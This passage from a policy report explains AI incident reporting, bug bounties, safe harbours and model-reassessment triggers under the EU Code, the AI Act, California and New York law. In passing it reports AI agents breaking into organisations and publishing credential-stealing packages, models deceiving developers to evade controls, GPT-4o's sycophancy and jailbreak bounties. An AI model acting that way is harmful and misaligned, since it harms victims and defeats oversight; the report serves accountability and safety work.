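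Firms can also receive too many reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after receiving too many worthless AI-generated reports. A firm can discourage such reports by asking for the full conversation and the number of attempts that reproduced the flaw before it assigns an engineer. It should exempt reports of actual harm from this requirement, because a frightened customer will not have tested the flaw repeatedly.

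### Bug bounties and uninvited researchers

Traditional bug bounties pay for reports of security holes, such as a way to read another customer's data, and often exclude reports of harmful answers. Some AI companies have since added bounties for jailbreaks. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that made its ChatGPT agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Participants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement.

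A bounty like this attracts skilled people to a problem the company already worries about. It does little to uncover problems the company hasn't listed, and confidentiality may stop a participant from warning another company with the same weakness. The software firm should therefore also accept reports that don't qualify for a reward.

Researchers who test a product without an invitation risk losing their accounts or being sued by the provider, because terms of service often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards. The EU Code restrains signatories from retaliating against evaluators of the most advanced models, but it does not cover most products.

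American law offers researchers partial protection. Since May 2022, the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests for biased or medically wrong answers. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for such research, partly because it thought the main obstacle was the platforms' control over access.

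Companies can fill much of this gap by publishing a promise known as a *safe harbour*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped the state's "trust but verify" approach, supported safe harbours for outside evaluators. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard version for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it.

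A criminal could claim to be a researcher, so the promise should depend on what people do rather than on their credentials. The software firm could require testers to use their own accounts, stop as soon as they see someone else's data, take no more than they need to prove the flaw, and give the firm time to repair it before publishing. A thief who downloads 10,000 prescriptions would break those rules even if he called himself a researcher.

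### Warning other companies with the same flaw

Many AI products share a model or a training method, so a flaw in one may exist in others. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, one attack template worked on nine models. A researcher who finds such a flaw may not know which companies to tell, and has to find a contact at each.

The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to share information on vulnerabilities and threats. The agreement helps the largest laboratories but not the pharmacy's software firm, which isn't a member. The system proposed by Longpre and colleagues would also serve smaller companies, by sending each report it receives to every provider and deployer concerned.

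Telling more companies also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking the attack before the repairs are ready, the chance of a leak is 18% with ten recipients and 64% with 50. It is safer to send the working attack only to the laboratories that can repair the models. Firms that build products could get a description of the danger without the attack's exact wording, along with a temporary defence such as switching off a tool. Everyone should agree on one publication date, because the first company to announce its repair may reveal the flaw in everyone else's product.

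### The EU Code's deadlines

Providers that have signed the EU Code must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm the model directly or indirectly caused.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
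| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A provider has longer to report a death than a cybersecurity breach, probably because a breach can still be spreading and a quick warning may protect others.

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be well after the incident. A reasonably likely link between the model and the harm is enough, even without proof that the model caused it. The Code allows delay in "exceptional circumstances" but doesn't define them.

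The first report must cover seven points, to the best of the provider's knowledge:

1. when the incident started and ended
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events
4. the model involved
5. the material that shows how the model was involved
6. what the provider has done or plans to do
7. what it recommends that the authorities do

The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs, the outputs and any safeguards that failed. It also describes related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses. If the provider doesn't have some of the information yet, it must say so in the report. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

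Providers must keep their records for at least five years from the incident or from the date of the document, whichever is later. According to a recital in the European Commission's text of the Code, the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a provider learns of an incident. A provider that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had little to report about Anthropic's earliest sandbox incident of 2026, which came to light months later. Such a provider needs a way to stop automatic deletion as soon as someone suspects an incident, subject to data-protection law.

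### A breach from discovery to final report

Suppose an attacker uses a laboratory's model to break into a payroll company on 20 February. The laboratory learns about the break-in on 1 March, when the company's investigators send it fragments of the attacker's code.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The laboratory matches the code to its own logs, learns of its model's involvement and stops the logs from being deleted. The five-day clock starts. |
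| 6 March | The first report is due. |
| 3 April | The first update is due, four weeks after the first report. |
| 20 April | The laboratory resolves the incident. |
| 19 June | The final report is due, 60 days after resolution. |

The four weeks run from the first report, so if the laboratory had filed on 3 March, its first update would have been due on 31 March. If the incident had still been open at the end of April, a second update would have been due on 1 May.

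An incident counts as resolved only when the provider has taken measures to repair the harm where possible and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. Besides closing the attacker's account on 2 March, the laboratory would need, for example, to find out why its safeguards allowed the attack and to help the payroll company recover. The final deadline depends on when the incident is resolved, so a slow investigation can delay the root-cause analysis for months, although the laboratory must keep sending updates.

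The Code has no rule for harm that is discovered later. If the laboratory learned on 14 March that the break-in had also led to a death, the ten-day deadline, counted from 1 March, would already have passed. The laboratory should report the death immediately and not wait for the April update.

### Article 73 and the Commission's guidance

Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, and its deadlines are similar. Providers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

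Within those limits, a provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete first report and complete it later, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. Article 73 does not require updates every four weeks and has no separate category for cybersecurity breaches. A breach counts only if it leads to one of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. These are broadly the harms in the table above, apart from the breach itself.

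The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system that also makes providers accountable. The draft tries to clarify terms that the law firm DLA Piper (2025) calls undefined or vague. For instance, whether property damage counts as serious depends partly on how permanent it is. It also separates the duties of providers from those of other operators.

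The definition works less well for general-purpose models because legislators wrote it for systems. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, "property" in the definition appears to mean physical objects. On that reading, the Act would not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in, which damaged nothing physical. The Commission's guidelines and the EU Code both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds the courts. The institute thinks the wider reading is right because the duty exists to inform regulators about systemic risks. That argument is persuasive, but a provider could still cite the wording to avoid reporting.

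OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but it did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded the registry for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

The Act may not cover an incident that involves only unreleased models either, because it generally applies to models on the EU market. An internal OpenAI model was the main cause of the Hugging Face break-in, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released two days earlier, was also involved. If only the internal model had been involved, a duty to report under the Act would have been far less certain.

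### California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act have the same four categories of "critical safety incident":

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

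The payroll breach would probably fit none of these, so the laboratory would not have to report it in either state. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California said that even the more dramatic Hugging Face incident did not meet SB 53's threshold.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a qualifying incident to report it to California. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that one has. The "reasonable belief" trigger makes it harder for a developer to delay reporting by leaving its investigation unfinished. A developer that discovered a qualifying incident on 1 March would have to report it to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March.

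| | EU Code | Article 73 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers that have signed | Providers of high-risk systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| First report | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 2, 10 or 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | As in California |
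| Later reports | Every four weeks, then a final report | A complete report if the first was incomplete | Optional | Optional |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Market surveillance authority | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |

The American reports also require much less information. According to SB 53 at Counsel Stack, a California report includes the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York reports include the same information. Neither state asks for a root cause, so an official could learn that a model escaped its developer's control without learning how to prevent a recurrence. Both states, however, let members of the public file reports, which the EU Code covers only indirectly, through a request that providers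 tell people where they can report.

California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois has passed a law with a similar definition of an incident. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* compares the three laws.

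California may soon require wider incident reporting. In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI wants the extension to cover a fairly narrow set of incidents, namely conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. On 18 November, the state published recommendations that include wider incident reporting (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

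The Institute for Law & AI would make certain events reportable even if nobody is hurt, including autonomous cyberattacks and cases where a model circumvents its developer's controls. It would also cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the 10^26 threshold. Both changes would make the law easier to apply. A developer can usually establish whether its model attacked someone, but can dispute for weeks whether the attack showed "materially increased catastrophic risk".

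### Cases the deadlines do not settle

The cause of an incident is often still uncertain when the time limit for reporting it may already have started. Suppose a patient dies after a hospital's triage tool ranks him as non-urgent and a nurse also misses his symptoms. The EU definition includes the word "indirectly", so the tool need not be the only cause, and the provider should report the death if the low ranking could reasonably have delayed his treatment. If the provider waits until it is certain, it will probably miss the deadline, but it can state its doubts in the report and correct the report later.

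A company can also limit what it knows by not investigating, so it should log when it first suspected an incident and have one named person decide within a day whether to report it. If that person decides not to report, the log should include the reason and the evidence that would change the decision.

Reporting near misses is mostly voluntary. Under the EU Code, providers are asked for data on near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident, so a provider with a hundred near misses and no serious incident may have nothing to file. The Institute for Law & AI argues that a near miss should be reportable in the EU if it indicates a material increase in systemic risk. A limit of this kind is necessary because the important reports would be hard to find if the software firm sent a regulator every draft that a pharmacist corrected. The firm should still record every corrected draft,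 because ten dangerous drafts with the same cause are a good reason to fix that cause, even if the pharmacist caught them all.

Some harm is visible only to the deployer. If a customer collapses at home after following the pharmacy assistant's advice, the family will probably call the pharmacy, and the conversation will look like any other in the laboratory's logs. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, deployers of those systems must inform the provider immediately of a serious incident. The pharmacy assistant is not on the high-risk list, so the contract has to include this duty.

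Without such a duty, the report can be very late even if everyone meets the deadlines. Suppose the customer collapses on 1 March and the pharmacy hears on 4 March. It tells the software firm on 8 March, and the firm tells the laboratory on 15 March. If the laboratory then takes the full 15 days allowed for serious harm to health, the AI Office hears on 30 March. A clause giving each company one day to pass on a report of injury would save nine days. The pharmacy should send the conversation's identifier and leave out the customer's name unless an authority needs it.

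### Incident databases and under-reporting

Public databases are the easiest way to learn from other companies' incidents. Anyone can submit incidents to the AI Incident Database, and editors review the submissions. The database relies largely on news stories. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in the news.

Before launch, the software firm could search these databases for wrong doses and mistaken orders, and turn each case into a test. The databases are much less useful for measuring how common a harm is. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before, but the increase could come from more failures, more people using AI or more journalists writing about it. The database will also probably miss a wrong dose in a small Polish town, which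 is less newsworthy than a chatbot's insult to a celebrity.

The events of 2026 suggest that serious incidents go unreported too. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic found the break-ins only because it went looking. These cases show that incidents can stay hidden for months, but we can't estimate from them what share of incidents do.

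Under-reporting is better measured in medicine. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%, even though doctors have had official reporting systems for decades. The rate for AI could be lower because companies keep automatic logs, or higher because people may not realise that an AI system contributed to the harm.

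A company can roughly estimate how many harmful answers it has missed by comparing two sources. Suppose monitoring finds 20 harmful answers in a year and complaints reveal 15, with five on both lists, so the company knows about 30. Complaints caught a quarter of the cases that monitoring found. If they also caught a quarter of all cases, the total would be 60, and the company would have missed 30. This assumes that the two sources work independently. In practice, the worst cases are more likely to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low.

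### Confidentiality and shared learning

Companies report more candidly if they don't expect their reports to be made public. A report may also contain a working attack, a victim's medical details or trade secrets. California and New York therefore exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Each state will publish an anonymised annual summary instead. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later.

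An annual summary is too slow and too general to stop other companies from repeating a mistake. California may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 doesn't provide for sharing them with other developers exposed to the same failure. The AI Act lets EU regulators exchange confidential information with foreign counterparts under certain conditions, so the AI Office could tell American officials about an incident that American law didn't require anyone to report. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, concludes that California will have to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, a concern that also applies to what other developers receive.

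American aviation handles this conflict better. NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others, removes identifying details and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the AI Office could adopt a softer version, treating providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and concentrating on monitoring them. This would encourage disclosure, but it could also let a careless company avoid penalties by reporting its incidents. The protection should therefore cover only the act of reporting, leaving regulators free to penalise the conduct behind the incident.

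Providers could also split each report in two. The confidential part would contain the victim's identity, the logs and the working attack. The part for other developers would explain what failed and how to check for it, and could go out at the same time as the first report. In the payroll case, other laboratories could learn in March which pattern of requests to search for in their logs, three months before the final report is due.

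## Deciding when to reassess, restrict or withdraw a model

After reporting an incident, a provider still has to decide whether the model can stay on the market as it is. It faces the same decision after a bad red-team result, a worrying trend in its monitoring or an outsider's flaw report. Managers may decide badly if they first consider the question only then, when the evidence is incomplete and taking a popular product offline would cost money. Setting *trigger points* in advance helps. These are conditions, such as a date, a capability gain or a new tool, that require a new assessment.

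### Lighter and full assessments under the EU Code

The European Commission's text of the EU Code describes two depths of assessment. The lighter one can consist of automated tests and need not meet the Code's full standards for evaluations. Providers run it throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they choose and justify in their safety framework, which describes how they manage systemic risk. They can define these points by time, training computation, stage of development, who has access, how much computing power the model uses to answer, or what its tools allow it to do. For example, a provider might rerun 500 automated biology questions every eight weeks and whenever it opens the model to a new group of users.

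In a full assessment, the provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It can reuse any earlier work that is still valid. The provider must complete a full assessment before the model first goes on the market, and again if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined".

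Grounds for reassessing a model include a material change in its abilities or in how people use it, a serious incident or near miss involving it or a similar model, and new evidence that earlier tests were misleading. The provider must also list in its Model Report the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold. Staff can check a specific condition, such as "an outside tester finds a universal jailbreak in under ten hours". If the report only mentions safeguards becoming "significantly less effective", they will probably argue about whether that has happened.

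Providers decide whether a risk is acceptable by comparing their test results with *risk tiers*, measurable levels of capability that they defined beforehand. They must add a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and attackers may bypass its safeguards. For example, a tier might start at a 60% success rate on a set of laboratory-planning tasks, and a model might score 52%. If the provider's past tests have underestimated models by up to ten points, the provider should treat the model as having reached the tier.

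If a deliberate change to the model, such as adding a browsing tool, would undermine the case, the provider must finish the full assessment and update the Model Report before putting the changed version on the market. Other events, such as a stranger publishing a jailbreak, can be assessed only after they happen. The Code gives the provider a "reasonable amount of time" to respond to these but doesn't define the phrase.

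### The six-month and twelve-month rules

Providers must also send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. The update has to draw on a full assessment, so putting a new date on the old report would not be enough. A provider can skip it in three cases:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and permitted actions have not changed since the last report.
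- The provider will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every identified risk.

The first exception deserves the most caution, because a model can stay the same while attackers get better at misusing it. The provider would still have to update the report if new attacks undermined its case, but only if somebody noticed them. The second exception depends on a forecast of when the provider will release a new model. If that release is delayed by three months, the provider should send the overdue update, although the Code has no explicit rule for delays.

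A provider needs to review its safety framework every 12 months after a model goes on the market, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds to doubt the framework. It checks whether its procedures suit the models it expects to have over the next year and whether staff followed those procedures. It must record each departure from them and the reason for it. METR (2025) has published a template framework that providers could adapt, which includes trigger points for lighter and full evaluations.

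### Triggers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

These three companies have signed the EU Code, but they also have frameworks of their own, which work differently.

Anthropic reassesses its models mostly on a schedule. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released to the public and some that only its staff use. Its *Risk Report* (2026) is dated August, so the next one is due by February 2027.

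Anthropic's policy requires an extra analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when the company publicly releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. The second is when it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or from automating AI research. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish the analysis. The policy gives no numerical threshold for "significantly", so both triggers depend on the company's judgement.

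OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* relies on capability thresholds. Under it, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks of severe harm. At the "Critical" threshold, the company must have safeguards in place during development too. The framework also covers significant changes to how customers can use an existing model, such as allowing them to fine-tune it.

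The Critical threshold had its first real test in 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI thought its Astra model might reach the threshold for cybersecurity and began rewriting the framework. New monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%. After more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, as it reported in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards instead of abandoning the model, so even its highest threshold sets conditions for going ahead.

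OpenAI's rules are now spread over several documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit EU and Californian requirements, but the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would add a trigger well before release.

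Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, requires a full capability assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. After each later round of training, Google checks whether the model has gained meaningful new capabilities. If it has, and the gain could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk, Google repeats the full assessment.

Google also sets an "alert threshold" a little below each critical level. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that a model reaching this threshold may reach the critical level before the next scheduled assessment. Google then analyses the risk and draws up a response, but it can also move the threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. Moving it makes sense if the original threshold was too cautious, but it also saves work, so someone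 outside the product team should approve the change.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, July 2026 | *Preparedness Framework* 2, April 2025, with the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 | *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1, April 2026 |
| Usual timing | Every three to six months | Before deployment, and during development for Critical models | Before first release, with checks after later training |
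| Main event trigger | A significantly more capable or riskier model | A model reaching High or Critical, or a significant change in its use | A capability gain that could undermine the case for release |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" |

The last entry is vague. A critique, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new, lower warning levels but finds the governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement. The objection about internal judgement also applies to some extent to the other two companies, since their own executives make the final decision. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the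 argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The policy still allows the company to pause, and on 30 November 2026 it announced that it had. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it has stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. A voluntary pause can be as effective as a compulsory one, but outsiders cannot rely on the company to pause again.

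### Fixed dates and event triggers

NIST's report on monitoring, AI 800-4, leaves the right frequency open, and the companies' different choices suggest that nobody has settled it. With a fixed date, nobody needs to notice a problem first, and outsiders can easily check whether a report arrived on time.

A deadline can encourage hurried work. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and found that the delay had allowed better testing. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushing evaluations. The longer interval may well have improved each test, though it doubled the time a change could go unexamined.

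Event triggers and scheduled reassessments work best together, because triggers are faster when they work but can miss weaknesses. Suppose a serious weakness appears at a random time and the provider reassesses its model every six months. Even if the next assessment is certain to find the weakness, it will go undetected for about 91 days on average. If monitoring catches 80% of such weaknesses within a week and the scheduled assessment finds the rest, the average falls to about 24 days. With event triggers alone, the provider might never find the remaining 20%.

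Gradual change can fail to set off an event trigger if each update seems too small to matter. Ten updates that each improve a dangerous skill by 3% compound to a 34% improvement. Google avoids this problem by comparing a new version with the last one that had a full assessment. The pharmacy's software firm should likewise compare each update with the version the pharmacists last tested thoroughly, even if several smaller updates have come out since.

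### From adjusting a filter to withdrawing the model

If an assessment shows that a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the EU Code requires the provider to deal with it before going ahead. The provider can keep the model off the market, restrict its use, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. It must also add safeguards and reassess the risks. The table shows how the software firm might apply similar responses to the pharmacy assistant. The evidence and division of authority in the table are suggestions.

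| Response | Example | Evidence needed | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust a filter | Block one dangerous combination of painkillers | One unsafe answer that staff can reproduce | Engineer on duty |
| Limit a feature or group of users | Switch off advice on combining medicines in Polish | Several unsafe answers, or a single serious one with an unknown cause | Safety lead |
| Return to an earlier version | Restore last month's model | A comparison showing that the old version lacks the fault and has no worse one | Safety lead and head of engineering |
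| Pause | Stop signing up pharmacies and releasing updates | A serious fault with no tested repair | An executive outside the product team |
| Withdraw | Take the assistant offline everywhere | A serious risk that milder steps cannot contain | Chief executive, who informs the board |

The firm doesn't have to try the steps in order. If the assistant is recommending fatal doses and nobody knows why, the engineer on duty should be able to switch it off at once and explain later. Turning it back on should require a more senior person's approval and a successful test. Because a poisoning is irreversible, the firm should accept the higher chance of an unnecessary shutdown, which it can reverse within hours.

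The evidence needed also depends on how much harm waiting could do. Suppose a reported fault has a 10% chance of being real and, if real, would produce two dangerous answers a day. Waiting a day would then lead to 0.2 dangerous answers on average. If switching off the feature meant that 300 customers had to phone a pharmacist, most firms would probably switch it off while they investigated. Withdrawing the whole assistant on the same evidence would be harder to justify, because it would also stop customers from getting harmless help with opening hours and deliveries.

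An earlier version of a model may have weaknesses that the new one fixed, so its past use doesn't guarantee that returning to it is safe. The firm should rerun its attack suite on the old version first, unless the danger is too urgent. It also has to keep the old version in working order. It can't return to a model that the laboratory has already retired, so its contract should guarantee a period when both versions are available.

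Under the EU Code, the person who judges risk at a large provider should not also be responsible for selling the product. An executive in charge of research or products can be responsible for managing the risks, but another executive, without such responsibilities, must monitor how the company manages them. A board committee oversees both executives, and an internal auditor or similar person checks the work. A smaller provider can give these jobs to fewer people.

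Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. NIST's voluntary framework recommends that organisations assign responsibility for deactivating a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI's reversal of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows that a company can receive a correct warning and still make the wrong decision. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, including when they described bad ideas or expressed anger.

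OpenAI wrote on 2 May that the new version had done well in its standard tests and that a small group of users in a trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage of a release, so the testers had only their impression to go on. The company gave more weight to the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision.

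The user trial was a weaker check than it appeared. The update included an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People often like being agreed with, so this signal could reward flattery, and a trial that measured whether users liked the new version would tend to reward it too. A larger trial would have made the result more precise without fixing this problem. OpenAI needed a different measure, such as whether the model still corrected a user who was wrong.

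The fault became obvious within days, as users shared examples online and OpenAI reviewed their feedback. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Making the partial change first was sensible because it protected users while engineers prepared the full rollback.

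OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even without perfect measurements. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates first. The first change is probably the most useful, because it lets an expert's doubts influence the decision before anyone has turned them into a test. A company could respond to one tester's concern by delaying the update for two days while someone designs a quick test of it, rather than letting any single tester stop every update.

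The triggers for systemic risk might not have caught this fault. The update clearly changed the model's tendencies, but excessive flattery isn't obviously a large-scale risk of the kind the EU Code covers. Companies therefore also need triggers for ordinary harms.

### A withdrawal ordered by the government

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is in practice a licensing system, although the president's order of 2 June disclaimed creating one.

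The government can thus act quickly when a company won't, which could be valuable if a model posed an immediate danger. But export controls are designed to restrict who may receive a technology. They don't provide a public test that a model must fail before the government orders its withdrawal, or pass before it can return. Without one, a provider cannot know in advance what evidence would satisfy the government, and outsiders cannot judge whether the decision was about safety. American export-control law also exempts most such decisions from the usual rules on public comment and court review.

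A better procedure would require the government to state the risk, at least confidentially to the provider, and to say what evidence would end the restriction. The restriction could also expire on a set date unless officials justified an extension. The AI Act has a similar provision that lets the Commission open a dialogue with the provider before demanding measures.

Whether or not the withdrawal was justified, a firm whose product depended on one of the two models needed a substitute for almost three weeks. If it switched in a hurry, it may have used a model it had never tested with its own instructions and tools. The pharmacy's software firm should choose a substitute in advance, run the attack suite on it twice a year and practise the switch. Some features may have to stay off until the original model returns.

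### Why downloadable weights change the decision

A provider cannot effectively restrict or withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights. It can delete the file from its website and change the licence, but existing copies will still run. Careful companies may stop using them if asked, but criminals will ignore the request. A better filter wouldn't help either, because people running their own copies can leave it out.

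Permanence also has advantages, since a pharmacy that runs its own copy won't lose it if the provider goes bankrupt. The provider therefore has to decide before release whether these benefits outweigh a harm it could never reverse. It should test the model as an attacker might modify it, including after brief training to remove its refusals, because a good result with the safeguards in place would be largely irrelevant.

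*Staged release* delays the irreversible step of releasing a model's weights. The EU Code's examples include giving access to vetted users first, widening access in response to monitoring, and holding back downloadable weights at first. A provider might start with its own staff, move on to 200 vetted companies, then open a hosted version to the public, and release the weights last, if at all. Until it releases the weights, it can still cut off access.

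Companies are using the early stages for their strongest models. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google gave only a restricted group access to Gemini 4 Argon in September. OpenAI now has separate safeguards for research, staff use and outside customers.

However, an early release stage without incidents can be misleading. If 2,000 vetted users each have 20 conversations, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has only about a one in three chance of appearing. Vetted users are also less likely to attempt misuse, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how the public will behave. The provider should have red teams imitate attackers during this stage and decide beforehand what result would stop it from moving to the next stage.

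Staged release disadvantages people outside the chosen group. Large companies may get a stronger model months before a small firm or university, and independent researchers may be unable to check the provider's claims. Providers can reduce this unfairness by reserving places for researchers and smaller organisations. Delaying the release of weights is also harder to justify if equally capable models can already be downloaded, because an attacker would gain little from one more.

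### A year in the life of a hypothetical model

Suppose a laboratory that has signed the EU Code puts its most capable model on the EU market on 11 January 2027. It has decided to run lighter tests before each update and each expansion of access.

| Date | Trigger | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2026 | Two weeks before release | Confirms its safety framework by this date at the latest |
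| 11 January 2027 | First release | Gives the AI Office a Model Report based on a full assessment, and opens the model to 200 vetted companies |
| 1 March | Wider access | Runs lighter tests, reviews seven weeks of monitoring and opens the hosted model to the public |
| 19 April | Further training | Compares the new version with January's, finds a small improvement that doesn't affect its case, and releases it |
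| 9 July | Six months since the last report, on 11 July | Completes a full assessment and sends an updated Model Report |
| 20 September | New browsing tool | Launches the tool after finishing a full assessment and updating the report |
| 8 November | A universal jailbreak appears on a forum, which is a condition listed in the Model Report | Blocks the known wording, limits the browsing tool to vetted companies and starts a full assessment |
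| 6 December | The assessment ends | Restores the tool with a stronger safeguard and sends another updated report |
| 11 January 2028 | Twelve months since release | Completes the review of its safety framework by this date |

The laboratory can't use the first exception to skip the July report, because April's training slightly changed the model's capabilities. Each updated report restarts the six-month count, so the December 2027 report moves the next deadline to June 2028. If the November jailbreak leads to a serious incident, the much shorter deadlines for incident reports also apply.

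The software firm also needs a calendar, and several of its dates depend on the laboratory's. The April update and the September tool could each change how the pharmacy assistant behaves, even if the laboratory finds no systemic risk. The firm should ask for at least two weeks' notice of each change and keep the old version running until it has finished its own tests.

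## Judging whether the oversight is working

A company can run every test on schedule and still learn nothing from the results. Board members, auditors and regulators often see only summaries that the programme's own managers wrote, so they should ask for records that would look different if the programme were failing.

### Evidence to ask for

| Task | Evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Dated findings, each linked to a repair and to repeat test results | Findings closed without a retest |
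| Outside testing | The contract, the version tested, the dates of access and the evaluator's own report | Only the company's summary is available |
| Containing risky tests | The isolation check before each test and the latest trial of the stop procedure | Nobody has tried the stop procedure |
| Monitoring | Alarms raised, reviewed and dismissed, and the share of known cases that the monitor caught | No estimate of what the monitor misses |
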